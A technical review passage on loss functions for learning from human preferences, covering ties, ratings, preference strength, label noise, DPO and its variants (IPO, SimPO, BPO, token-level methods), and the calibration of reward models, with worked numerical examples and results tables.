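Fine-tuning often improves some answers while making others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss had fallen.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the version of a model that the developer would prefer if its only data is which response was better in each comparison. Suppose one version corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and another improves the style of two other answers. Counting wins favours the second version by two to one, even if the developer would prefer the first.

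A proper loss recovers the fraction of people who prefer one answer to another, but even an accurate fraction doesn't measure how much the difference matters. For example, nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, and nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it. A Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both improvements similar score differences.

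Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than asking for a choice. They fitted score differences to the stated payments with a squared loss. On held-out pairs, their model's squared error in predicting payments was 56% smaller than that of a model trained on choices alone. Some of that gap may come from a difference in units. The choice-trained model's scores are log-odds, so it could order pairs perfectly by importance and still have a large squared error.

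### Vote shares and ties

When several annotators label the same pair, the simplest way to keep more information than a single hard label is to use their vote share as a soft label. Shares from three votes are much noisier than shares from thirty, so it makes sense to weight each pair by its number of votes.

Suppose 50% of annotators prefer the first of two responses, 20% prefer the second and 30% call it a tie. One approach, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes for chatbot rankings, counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. The first response then has 65% of the wins and a lead of 0.62. Dropping the ties instead gives it 71% and a lead of 0.92.

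Two older models treat a tie as a third outcome. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, the first response wins with probability σ(v − α), the second wins with probability σ(−v − α), and a tie has the remaining probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes this as the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by α. The logistic loss with a margin uses the same two win probabilities, but here the data include the ties that the margin implies. In the example, the model fits exactly with v = α = 0.69.

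In Davidson's 1970 model, wins, losses and ties are in the ratio e^(v/2) : e^(−v/2) : ν, where ν controls how common ties are. In the example, v = 0.92 and ν = 0.95. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to first deciding whether there is a tie and, if there isn't, picking a winner with the ordinary sigmoid.

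If Davidson's model is right, a developer can therefore drop the ties and still fit the correct scores with the logistic loss. This doesn't work under Rao-Kupper, where the first response in the example wins 71% of the decided comparisons but the sigmoid of its lead is 67%. The two models also differ on lopsided pairs. With the parameters fitted above, the chance of a tie at a lead of 3 is 7% under Rao-Kupper and 17% under Davidson. Checking how often annotators declare ties on such pairs would help developers choose between the models, but it requires data that keep the ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which applies a tie-aware model to reward learning, calls for human-labelled datasets of this kind.

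### Grades

Annotators can also grade each response separately, and a model can learn the grades by regression. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares this with Bradley-Terry training on two versions of the HelpSteer2 dataset, one with grades and one with preferences. Regression did much better across many base models, though the gap was much smaller for stronger ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the grades carry more information than preferences and the preference version leaves out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart.

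*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines ratings with comparisons. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for those digits. A response's probability of winning is the chance that a rating drawn for it is higher than one drawn for the other response, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the preferred response. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which ratings are continuous and follow a Gumbel distribution with a fixed width.

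When the model is in use, a response's reward is its average rating, which the loss doesn't fully determine. Suppose the first response gets a 6 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3, while the second always gets a 5. The first then wins 70% of the time, so the loss on the 70% pair is as low as possible, but the first response's average rating is only 4.5, so it ranks below the second. Other comparisons may rule out such a solution. Region flooding tuning, an extension of the method, guides the ratings more directly by using labels of bad, normal or good to steer them towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9.

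On the same data, replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,000 role-playing examples, with and without an equal amount of general data. The table shows the share of test pairs each version ranked correctly.

| Loss | Role-playing data only | General data added |
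|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Ordinal | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Ordinal with region flooding tuning | 72.1% | 75.8% |

The differences between the losses are small. With general data added, the Bradley-Terry model with a margin outperforms the model trained with the plain ordinal loss. Adding that data improved every model by at least three percentage points, more than any change of loss did.

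### Strength of preference

If annotators report how strongly they prefer one response to another, a developer can use that strength as a margin inside the loss or as a weight on the whole loss. A margin trains the model to put a larger score difference between the responses when the preference is stronger, whereas a weight doesn't change the optimal score difference for a pair as long as every label on that pair has the same weight.

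Weights that vary between annotators change the probability the model learns. If the 30% who prefer the second response get three times the weight of the others because they feel strongly, the first response's share falls from 70% to 44%, and the second response scores higher. This may be the right choice for a developer who cares about total satisfaction, but 44% is no longer the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. *AdaJudge* (2026) weights each pair by the square root of its preference strength and also uses the focal loss, which pulls its probabilities towards 50%.

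Numerical ratings of preference strength tend to be inconsistent between annotators. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. The model's current score difference on the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. The method clips this margin to a fixed range because training was unstable without a limit.

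The idea was tested by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, using differences between AI-generated ratings as the true preference strengths. The table compares six versions. The last column shows how often a larger reward model scored a version's answers higher than those of the version without a margin.

| Training | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with true strength | Win rate |
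|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| True strength as margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| True strength as weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, each equally represented | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, drawn at random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The version that ranked the most pairs correctly did not lead to the best answers. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it learned many weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones. The version that used random draws had the highest win rate despite ordinary ranking accuracy. In those draws, strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two. Its lead over the version with true margins is within the reported uncertainty, but both are well ahead of the version with a fixed margin. These results are evidence against judging a reward model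 by ranking accuracy alone when its scores will be used to train a language model. However, the judge was trained on UltraFeedback, so it may favour models that reproduce that dataset's ratings of strength.

### Wrong labels and real disagreement

Suppose annotators click the wrong button on a random 10% of labels. If they actually prefer the first response in a pair 70% of the time, it wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the labels, and a proper loss recovers 66%. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the original 70% by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8, since (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7.

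Such errors shrink large score differences the most. The difference falls from 0.85 to 0.66 on the 70% pair and from 4.60 to 2.11 on a 99% pair. The order of the responses stays the same, so best-of-n sampling is unaffected in principle, but no single change to β can restore both differences.

Label smoothing has the same effect as wrong labels. It replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1, so the average target on the 70% pair is again 66%. If 10% of the labels are already wrong, smoothing adds to the distortion instead of correcting it, lowering the target from 66% to 63%. Smoothing helps when a pair has only one label, because the ordinary logistic loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, while the smoothed loss is lowest at a lead of 2.2.

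To correct for a known error rate ε during training, one can replace φ(v) with

((1 − ε)φ(v) − εφ(−v)) / (1 − 2ε),

whose average over noisy labels equals the average of φ over clean ones. Nishimori and colleagues credit an earlier method, robust DPO, with applying this idea to preferences. With ε = 0.1, the correction in effect gives each winner a target of 112.5% and each loser −12.5%. These average out to 70% over many labels on the 70% pair, but on a pair with only one label the loss falls without limit as the winner's lead grows. A safer alternative is to use the ordinary log loss on the prediction 0.1 + 0.8σ(v), which can't fall below −log 0.9, although it is no longer convex.

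Nishimori and colleagues propose losses that don't require knowing the error rate. A loss is symmetric if φ(v) + φ(−v) is a constant K. Random errors then change the expected loss from C to (1 − 2ε)C + εK, which has the same minimiser for any error rate ε below one half. One example is φ(v) = σ(−v), a rescaled version of the sigmoid loss described earlier. Its expected value has no minimum, so training doesn't fix the scale of the scores, and they can't be read as probabilities.

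They also claim that errors that favour one side are equivalent to random errors, because swapping the two responses flips the label. This holds only if the order of the responses is unrelated to what they are. Suppose GPT-4 always writes the first response, 40% of annotators truly prefer it, and the other 60% mislabel in its favour 40% of the time. The first response then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the labels, and a symmetric loss learns to prefer the wrong response. Shuffling the order doesn't help, because the errors still favour GPT-4's response in either position.

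All the corrections that use an error rate need an estimate of it, which vote shares alone can't provide. If 70% of labels favour the first response, either 30% of annotators prefer the second or everyone prefers the first and 30% of the labels are wrong. Asking the same people again can separate the two cases, unless they repeat their first answer from memory. Someone with a settled preference who makes random errors 10% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, however much annotators disagree with each other. Lopsided pairs can also limit the estimate, because if 95% of a large number of labels on some pair agree, a uniform error rate can't be above 5%.

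Overestimating the error rate makes the share of annotators with a real minority preference look smaller than it is. If the labels on the 70% pair contain no errors but a developer assumes that 20% are wrong, the correction raises 70% to 83%. The *Diverging Preferences* study traced most disagreements to differences of taste or ambiguous prompts, so a developer without repeated labels has more reason to assume a low error rate than a high one.

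## Direct preference optimisation as a loss on the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons and logistic loss as a reward model, but it computes the scores from the language model's probabilities. Researchers call the language model the policy when they treat it as a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Because the scores come from the policy, changing the loss also changes how the model writes.

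### Three steps to the loss

π(y) is the policy's probability of response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) set out the derivation as follows.

The first step is the objective of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. It asks for the policy that maximises

(average of r(y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

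where r is the reward. If the policy can be any distribution, the maximiser is

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A proper loss is already present here, because the KL divergence is the regret of the log loss. It is the extra average log loss from predicting the policy's responses with the reference model's probabilities.

The second step solves this equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels from the score difference:

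v = β [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))].

The log loss appears again, since log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the reference model's log loss on y minus the policy's. A response scores highly if training has lowered the model's log loss on it.

The third step is to treat σ(v) as the probability that the first response wins and minimise the log loss on the labels. This time the proper loss is defined over only two outcomes, and the sigmoid is its canonical inverse link.

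On the 70% pair, the expected loss is lowest at v = 0.85, as for a reward model. The policy at that point depends on β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either response. With β = 1, the policy favours the first response by 7 to 3. With β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 8.47, so the policy favours the first response by about 4,780 to 1. In both cases σ(v) is 70%. Minimising the proper loss therefore lets us recover the preference probability from the policy, but the policy doesn't necessarily write responses in proportion to the votes.

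The policy also depends on the reference model. If the reference model already gives the first response odds of 7 to 3, DPO with β = 1 multiplies those odds by another 7/3, and the policy writes the first response 84% of the time. Hu and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Under fairly mild assumptions, they prove that DPO and a broad class of its relatives cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without also moving the policy away from the votes on prompts where the reference model already matches them. Whether this is a flaw depends on the aim, because the objective in the first step does not require the policy to match the votes.

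A more basic difficulty is the assumption that the policy can be any distribution. Hu and colleagues prove that the equivalence with reinforcement learning no longer strictly holds once early stopping or weight decay restricts the policy. For example, suppose that the first of two responses gets 70% of the votes on one prompt and 99% on another, that the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and that β = 1. Suppose also that the policy must have the same log-ratio difference on both prompts. DPO matches the average vote, so the policy favours the first response 84.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the true scores matches the average score difference, which gives 93.8%.

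### One family of margin losses

Tang and colleagues generalise the third step by replacing the logistic loss with any suitable margin loss φ(v), and call the resulting family generalised preference optimisation. The squared loss gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), and the hinge loss gives a version of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Tang and colleagues prove that the best policy under each loss is also the best policy for a reward model that minimises the same loss, so the choice of φ has the same consequences as in reward modelling.

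Each loss has its own link function, and dividing by β magnifies the differences between the links. The table assumes β = 0.1, a reference model that assigns equal probability to both responses, and the IPO loss in the form (v − 1)².

| Method | v on the 70% pair | Policy's odds | v on a 99% pair | Policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | 4,780 to 1 | 4.60 | about 10²⁰ to 1 |
| IPO | 0.40 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 | 18,000 to 1 |
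| SLiC (hinge) | 1 | 22,000 to 1 | 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

The same β therefore permits very different amounts of drift. To compare the losses, Tang and colleagues expand them around v = 0, where training starts:

φ(v) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)v + ½φ″(0)v².

The linear term raises the winner above the loser, and the quadratic term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The pull's relative strength is β|φ″(0)/φ′(0)|, which is β/2 for the logistic loss and β for the squared loss. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with half the β. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so no quadratic term restrains the policy before the lead reaches 1.

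The quadratic term's pull covers only the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty of the first step covers whatever the policy generates. The pull also depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared responses change relative to each other. If both probabilities fall by a factor of ten, v stays the same, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody compared.

The original SLiC loss has a partial safeguard against this. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

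max(0, δ − log π(winner) + log π(loser)) − λ log π(y*),

where y* is a good response from the fine-tuning data or the best of several samples. The first term stops acting on a pair once the winner's log-probability leads by δ. The second rewards the model for keeping y* likely. There is no reference model in this loss, and the version in Tang and colleagues' family adds one but omits the second term.

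Tang and colleagues found that performance rose and then fell as they varied β and the length of training. The losses gave similar trade-offs between performance and drift, although the best β differed between losses. Comparing two losses at the same β may therefore mostly measure the difference in how strongly they regularise.

### Unanimous pairs

When every label on a pair favours the first response, the logistic loss keeps falling as v grows. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making the second response less likely, whatever the value of β. The paper that introduced IPO raised this objection to DPO. The penalty for leaving the reference model was supposed to limit the policy, but here it changes only how fast v grows.

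Unanimous data are common, even though truly unanimous preferences may not be. Hu and colleagues point out that some public datasets have two responses and a single label for each prompt. Every pair then looks unanimous, including the 70% pair. In practice, the end of training limits v, as does whatever the network has to share between prompts.

IPO instead defines the reward as a response's average chance of beating a response drawn from the reference model. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so with a drift penalty of weight τ, the log-ratios of two responses differ by at most 1/τ at the optimum. Suppose a prompt has only the two responses of the 70% pair, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If we count a response against itself as a tie, their average win rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the log-ratios should differ by 0.2/τ.

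Let ρ be the winner's lead, meaning its log-ratio minus the loser's. When the pairs come from the reference model, minimising the average of (ρ − 1/(2τ))² over the labels gives the same answer without first estimating the win rates. Each label sets a target of 1/(2τ) for ρ. The labels on the 70% pair conflict, so the best lead for the response that usually wins is only 0.2/τ. On a unanimous pair with τ = 0.1, the lead stops at 5, so the policy multiplies the reference model's odds by at most e⁵, or about 148.

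The squared loss penalises any lead beyond its target, which limits the harm from having only one label per pair. But a pair where 70% of people prefer the same response still gets a lead of 5 instead of 2 if it has a single label, the same as a pair on which everyone agrees.

### SimPO's length normalisation and margin

SimPO uses no reference model. It scores a response by β times the average log-probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Its loss is the logistic loss with a margin γ.

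Without a reference model, length would dominate the scores. The two answers about the necklace in the first example had 356 and 53 words. If each word had probability one half, their log-probabilities would be −247 and −37, a gap of 210 due only to length. In DPO, the reference model's log-probabilities contain much the same gap, so the ratio removes most of it, while SimPO removes it by averaging each answer's log-probability over its length.

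Zhou and colleagues justify this rule after the fact. They look for the single probability that best summarises all the token probabilities in a response. If KL divergence measures the fit, that probability is the geometric mean, whose logarithm is SimPO's average. If the Itakura-Saito divergence, another Bregman divergence, is used instead, it is the harmonic mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.30 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. Zhou and colleagues also connect the harmonic mean to methods that correct the log-probability by adding a term proportional to the response's length. In their derivation, the correction per token varies between responses, so a method with a fixed constant matches it only roughly.

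The margin changes the probability that a score difference represents, as worked out earlier. With one label per pair, the loss has no minimum with or without a margin, but the margin makes the loss steeper for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a lead of 1, the slope has magnitude 0.27 without a margin and 0.50 with γ = 1.

### Other divergences, choice models and losses

The log loss appears in all three steps of the derivation. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou and colleagues replace each appearance with something more general.

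Suppose a developer trains a policy and then starts a second round of training from it. The derivation requires the drift penalty to make that policy the best starting point, whatever the new rewards are. This requirement is the definition of properness, so the penalty has to be the regret of a proper loss, which is a Bregman divergence. A response's score is then the amount by which training has reduced that loss on the response, and the constant for each prompt still cancels.

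With the Brier loss and β = 1, for example, the score difference is

v = 2[(π(y₁) − π(y₂)) − (π_ref(y₁) − π_ref(y₂))].

If a prompt has only two responses and the reference model gives them equal probability, a policy with v = 0.85 produces the first response 71% of the time. But a response of several hundred tokens has a probability very close to zero, so even a large relative change in that probability hardly changes v. This seems a good practical reason to keep the logarithm, as most variants of DPO do.

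Zhou and colleagues next replace the Bradley-Terry model with the choice model described earlier, in which annotators may decline to choose. The first response's chance of being chosen is F(u₁ − u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the responses' scores and F is any strictly increasing function with F(v) + F(−v) ≤ 1. They derive this form from conditions on annotators, adapting an older theory that required infinitely many alternatives. Their set of responses is finite, so they fill the gaps between responses with lotteries, which show one of two responses at random.

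This is much broader than Bradley-Terry, but each response still has a single score. If A is at least as good as B, the conditions require A to beat C at least as often as B does. They therefore still rule out the earlier example, in which A beats B but B beats C far more often than A does.

Finally, the loss on the labels can be ψ(−v) for any strictly increasing ψ, convex or not. The table shows where Zhou and colleagues place some known methods. ORPO is another method without a reference model, RRHF learns from rankings of several responses, and AlphaPO changes the shape of the reward.

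| Method | Loss behind the penalty | Loss on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log | Log |
| ORPO | One-against-rest log | Log |
| IPO | Log | Squared |
| RRHF | Log | Matushita |
| AlphaPO | Modified log, not always proper | Log |

The IPO entry fits only after a change to the tails of its loss, because IPO's squared loss rises again beyond its target and a strictly increasing ψ rules this out. The RRHF entry corresponds to the Matushita loss, (√(μ² + v²) − v)/2 for a constant μ, in the limit μ = 0. That limit is max(0, −v), and minimising it gives two responses equal scores whenever annotators disagree. RRHF also has a term that rewards the best response directly.

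#### Does any loss fit any choice model?

Zhou and colleagues' main theorem is that for any strictly increasing functions ψ and F, where F takes values between 0 and 1, there is a strictly proper loss with ψ(v) = ℓ₀(F(v)). They conclude that every such loss works with every choice model of the kind they consider, so developers can ignore the choice model.

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion if "works" means recovering the assumed probabilities. A proper loss has two halves, and the theorem matches ψ to only one of them, the loss when the first response loses. The other half, ℓ₁, should apply when it wins. The training loss uses ψ in both cases, with the sign of v reversed. Over both kinds of label, the expected loss is

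C(v) = η ψ(−v) + (1 − η) ψ(v).

F does not appear in it. Setting the slope to zero gives

ψ′(v) / ψ′(−v) = η / (1 − η),

so the minimiser depends on the labels and on ψ alone. Under the assumed choice model, the share of first-response wins among annotators who choose has odds of F(v)/F(−v). Training therefore recovers the model's scores only if

ψ′(v) / ψ′(−v) = F(v) / F(−v)

for every v. The logistic loss and the Bradley-Terry model satisfy this, since both sides equal e^v. So does any pair in which ψ and F come from the same symmetric proper loss through its canonical link.

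The logistic loss does not recover the correct probability under Thurstone's Gaussian model. The 70% pair should have v = 0.52 under that model. At that value, the proper loss from the theorem would push v up by 0.27 for each win and down by 0.63 for each defeat, which balances at 70 wins to 30 defeats. The logistic loss pushes v up by 0.37 for each win, so v rises to 0.85, which corresponds to 80% under Thurstone's model. The policy still ranks the right response higher, but converting v to a probability requires the choice model that ψ implies.

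#### A small test of a non-convex loss

To show that convexity is dispensable, Zhou and colleagues tried a loss that follows the exponential loss e^(−v) when v is above log(2/a), and bends below that point so that it never exceeds a:

φ(v) = a − (a²/4)e^v for v < log(2/a).

A badly misranked pair then has limited influence. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained on the new loss for 200 steps of 8 pairs each, and an automatic judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on the exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained on the new loss won 44.6% of comparisons with a = 10, 54.5% with a = 6 and 53.0% with a = 3.

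They call this a toy experiment, and it is too small to settle much. As a grows, the new loss approaches the exponential loss, so the win rate should approach 50%. Instead, the largest a gave the result furthest from 50%, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large. They also did not compare the new loss with ordinary DPO.

The loss also illustrates the gap in the theorem. The ratio of its slopes at −v and v never exceeds a²/4, so a pair has no finite best score difference if η is above a²/(a² + 4). This limit is 96% for a = 10, 90% for a = 6 and 69% for a = 3. With a = 3, v therefore goes to infinity on the 70% pair even with unlimited labels. IPO was designed to prevent this failure on unanimous pairs.

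### Matching the odds

Bregman preference optimisation (BPO) changes the loss but keeps the link. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, treat the task as estimating a ratio, the odds against the first response. These odds are (1 − η)/η, or 3/7 for the 70% pair. The model's estimate is R = e^(−v), with v as in DPO. A Bregman divergence generated by a convex function h measures the mismatch between the estimate and the true odds.

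Since nobody observes η, they turn the divergence into a loss on single labels. If the first response wins, the loss is

R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R),

and if it loses, R and 1/R change places. One choice of h gives log(1 + R), which is DPO. Two others come from older methods of estimating ratios: KLIEP gives R + log R, and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) gives R² − 2/R.

All of these are margin losses, and differentiating the general formula shows that φ′(−v) = e^v φ′(v) for every h. The formula for reading a probability from a margin loss then gives σ(v), so the expected loss has a single minimum at the log-odds, even where the loss isn't convex. Kim and colleagues can therefore claim that the loss can change without changing the Bradley-Terry reading or the optimal policy, a claim that fails in the more general framework.

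The choice of h changes how hard each label pushes. Kim and colleagues recommend the scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), a family with an adjustable constant λ, scaled to match DPO at the start of training. The push from one label is (e^(λv) + e^(−(λ+1)v))/4, where v is the winner's lead.

| Loss | Push at v = 0 | At v = 0.85 | At v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| SBA, λ = −½ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
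| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP, rescaled) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF, rescaled) | 0.50 | 0.63 | 5.02 |

The second row is boosting's exponential loss applied to v/2. In the last two rows, the push on a correctly ranked pair never fades. This is harmless with plenty of labels per pair, because the pushes from the minority labels grow too. With one label per pair, no minority label opposes the push, so the objection about unanimous pairs applies more strongly than it does to DPO. Kim and colleagues found that a larger λ spread the score differences more widely, and they think this contributed to better results. Results improved with λ up to a point.

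The losses were tested by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the responses annotators had preferred. Entropy measures the variety of the model's output. The table also includes f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty with another f-divergence and so has a different target policy.

| Training | Win rate | Entropy |
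|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, chi-square | 53.5% | 2.37 |
| BPO, KLIEP | 48.5% | 2.90 |
| BPO, SBA | 57.0% | 3.01 |

SBA improved on DPO in both measures, while each version of f-DPO did better on one and worse on the other. Kim and colleagues used the same β and learning rate for every method, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that tuning each method separately could narrow the gaps.

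The evaluation of a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The length-corrected win rates were 33.9% for SLiC, 46.8% for IPO, 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO. Applying the SBA loss to SimPO's scores raised its win rate to 55.9%. The theorem about the optimal policy can't explain such gains, because it implies that all BPO losses on the same scores have the same optimum. The gains must arise because training, with limited data and imperfect optimisation, stops short of that optimum. *BSO* (2026), by another group, extends the approach to training with safety constraints and also treats DPO as the logistic member of the Bregman family.

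### Preferences between tokens

The losses so far all compare whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the ratio method to single tokens. At position t, it compares the winner's next token with the loser's, each given the text so far in its own response. A Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the winner's token is better.

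The two tokens follow different texts, so each has its own constant Z, and the two constants don't cancel as they do in DPO. The ratio needs a correction for the difference. One version, TBPO-Q, trains a small extra network to predict log Z. The other, TBPO-A, scores each token by its advantage over the average token at that point, which replaces Z with a KL divergence that the method can estimate from the two models. The loss is the average of a BPO loss over positions, up to the length of the shorter response.

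Nguyen and colleagues prove that with a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the policy that is optimal at every token under their model of preferences. The weak point is how they connect that model to the labels, which exist only for whole responses. They assume that the probability of one response beating another is the product of the probabilities at each position. If the first response has a 70% chance of winning at each of ten positions, its overall chance is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the second's is 0.3¹⁰, or 0.0006%. These don't add up to 100%, so they can't describe annotators who had to choose one of the two responses.

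The loss applies each label at every position. With unlimited labels on the 70% pair and no other constraints, every position would reach a score difference of 0.85. Over fifty positions, these differences add up to about 42. A difference that large between whole responses would imply a preference probability near 100% instead of 70%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate and say that the corrections stop it from attributing the whole preference to a single token. The corrections may make it a good way to train, but its scores don't give the probability that annotators prefer a response.

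The results are favourable for two models trained on versions of the UltraFeedback dataset, with scores averaged over six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO, SBA | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 |

Much of the gain over DPO came from grade-school mathematics problems, where TBPO-A raised Llama's score from 74.2 to 79.2. On 200 held-out dialogues, both versions of TBPO also had the highest length-corrected win rates and gave shorter answers than the other methods. BPO did slightly worse than DPO on both models here, although it had beaten DPO in Kim and colleagues' tests of open-ended answers. The ranking of these losses seems to depend at least as much on the task and the training setup as on the properties the theorems guarantee.

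## Whether trained models are calibrated, and how to correct them

A model trained with a strictly proper loss is guaranteed to give the true probabilities only if it minimizes that loss over all possible functions and the whole population of labels. In practice, training uses a limited set of functions and a limited set of labels, and either limit can leave the model miscalibrated. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking a reward model's calibration on held-out comparisons.

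### How training misses the true probabilities

A model that is too restricted may remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with a single input x. Positive cases are spread evenly between −1 and 3, negative cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0% for x below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression fits a sigmoid to these three steps, and the log loss is lowest at about σ(1.45x). When this model predicts 70%, the true probability is 50%, and when it predicts 85%, the true probability is 100%.

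The earlier model whose only input is which response is longer is also very limited, yet its 60% prediction is calibrated. It can change its prediction for longer responses without affecting any other prediction, whereas logistic regression can't change its output at one value of x alone. A reward model with one score per response has a restriction similar to logistic regression's, which is why the logistic loss gave three wrong probabilities in the earlier example with true values of 55%, 55% and 95%.

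A flexible model can have the opposite problem, overconfidence, when each pair has only one label. Suppose every pair has η = 0.7, and a network memorises which response won each comparison, scoring every observed winner 3 above the loser. It then assigns each winner a probability of 95%, and its training loss is 0.049, far below 0.611, the lowest possible average loss on fresh labels. A new annotator agrees with the recorded label only 58% of the time. On new labels for the same pairs, the network's loss is 1.31, about twice the loss from predicting 50% for every pair.

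A model can easily memorise the training data when they are separable, meaning that it can score every recorded winner above the loser. The logistic loss then has no minimum, as with a single unanimous pair, and the scores grow until training stops. Preference data are especially likely to be separable because most responses appear in only one comparison, so few labels contradict each other.

### Calibration without the best possible model

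A model can be calibrated even when its predictions are far from the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs lowers the expected value of a strictly proper loss. An adjustment replaces each predicted probability with another, based only on that probability and not on the input. Among all the cases where the model predicts 80%, the best replacement is how often the event actually happens. If it happens in 70% of those cases, changing the prediction to 70% lowers the expected loss, but if it happens in 80% of them, no change does.

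Their main theorem extends this to models that are nearly calibrated and to adjustments that a network could plausibly make. The change an adjustment makes must vary gradually, so that two nearly equal predictions move by nearly the same amount. The post-processing gap is the most that any such adjustment can lower the loss. To measure miscalibration, they multiply each case's outcome minus its prediction by a weight between −1 and 1, which may also vary only gradually with the prediction, and average the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. For the squared loss,

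(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

A similar theorem holds for the log loss, with the adjustments applied to the score instead of the probability. If no gradual adjustment of the scores lowers the log loss by more than 0.005, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. The earlier bound based on Pinsker's inequality required the model's loss to be within 0.005 of the lowest loss attainable by any function. This theorem doesn't require that, but it bounds only the average error over cases with similar predictions, not the error in each case.

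This may explain why large networks are often well calibrated without correction. A few extra layers could make a gradual adjustment, so a network trained until no such easy gains remain should have a small gap. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that minimises the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. The smooth calibration error is at most √λ if the allowed functions include every adjusted version of each model and an adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity. They describe the extension to ordinary gradient descent as speculative.

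The gap that matters is the one on new data. Older image classifiers memorised small training sets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. Models trained on massive datasets have nearly the same loss on training data and new data. A reward model trained for several passes over a small set of comparisons seems closer to the older classifiers.

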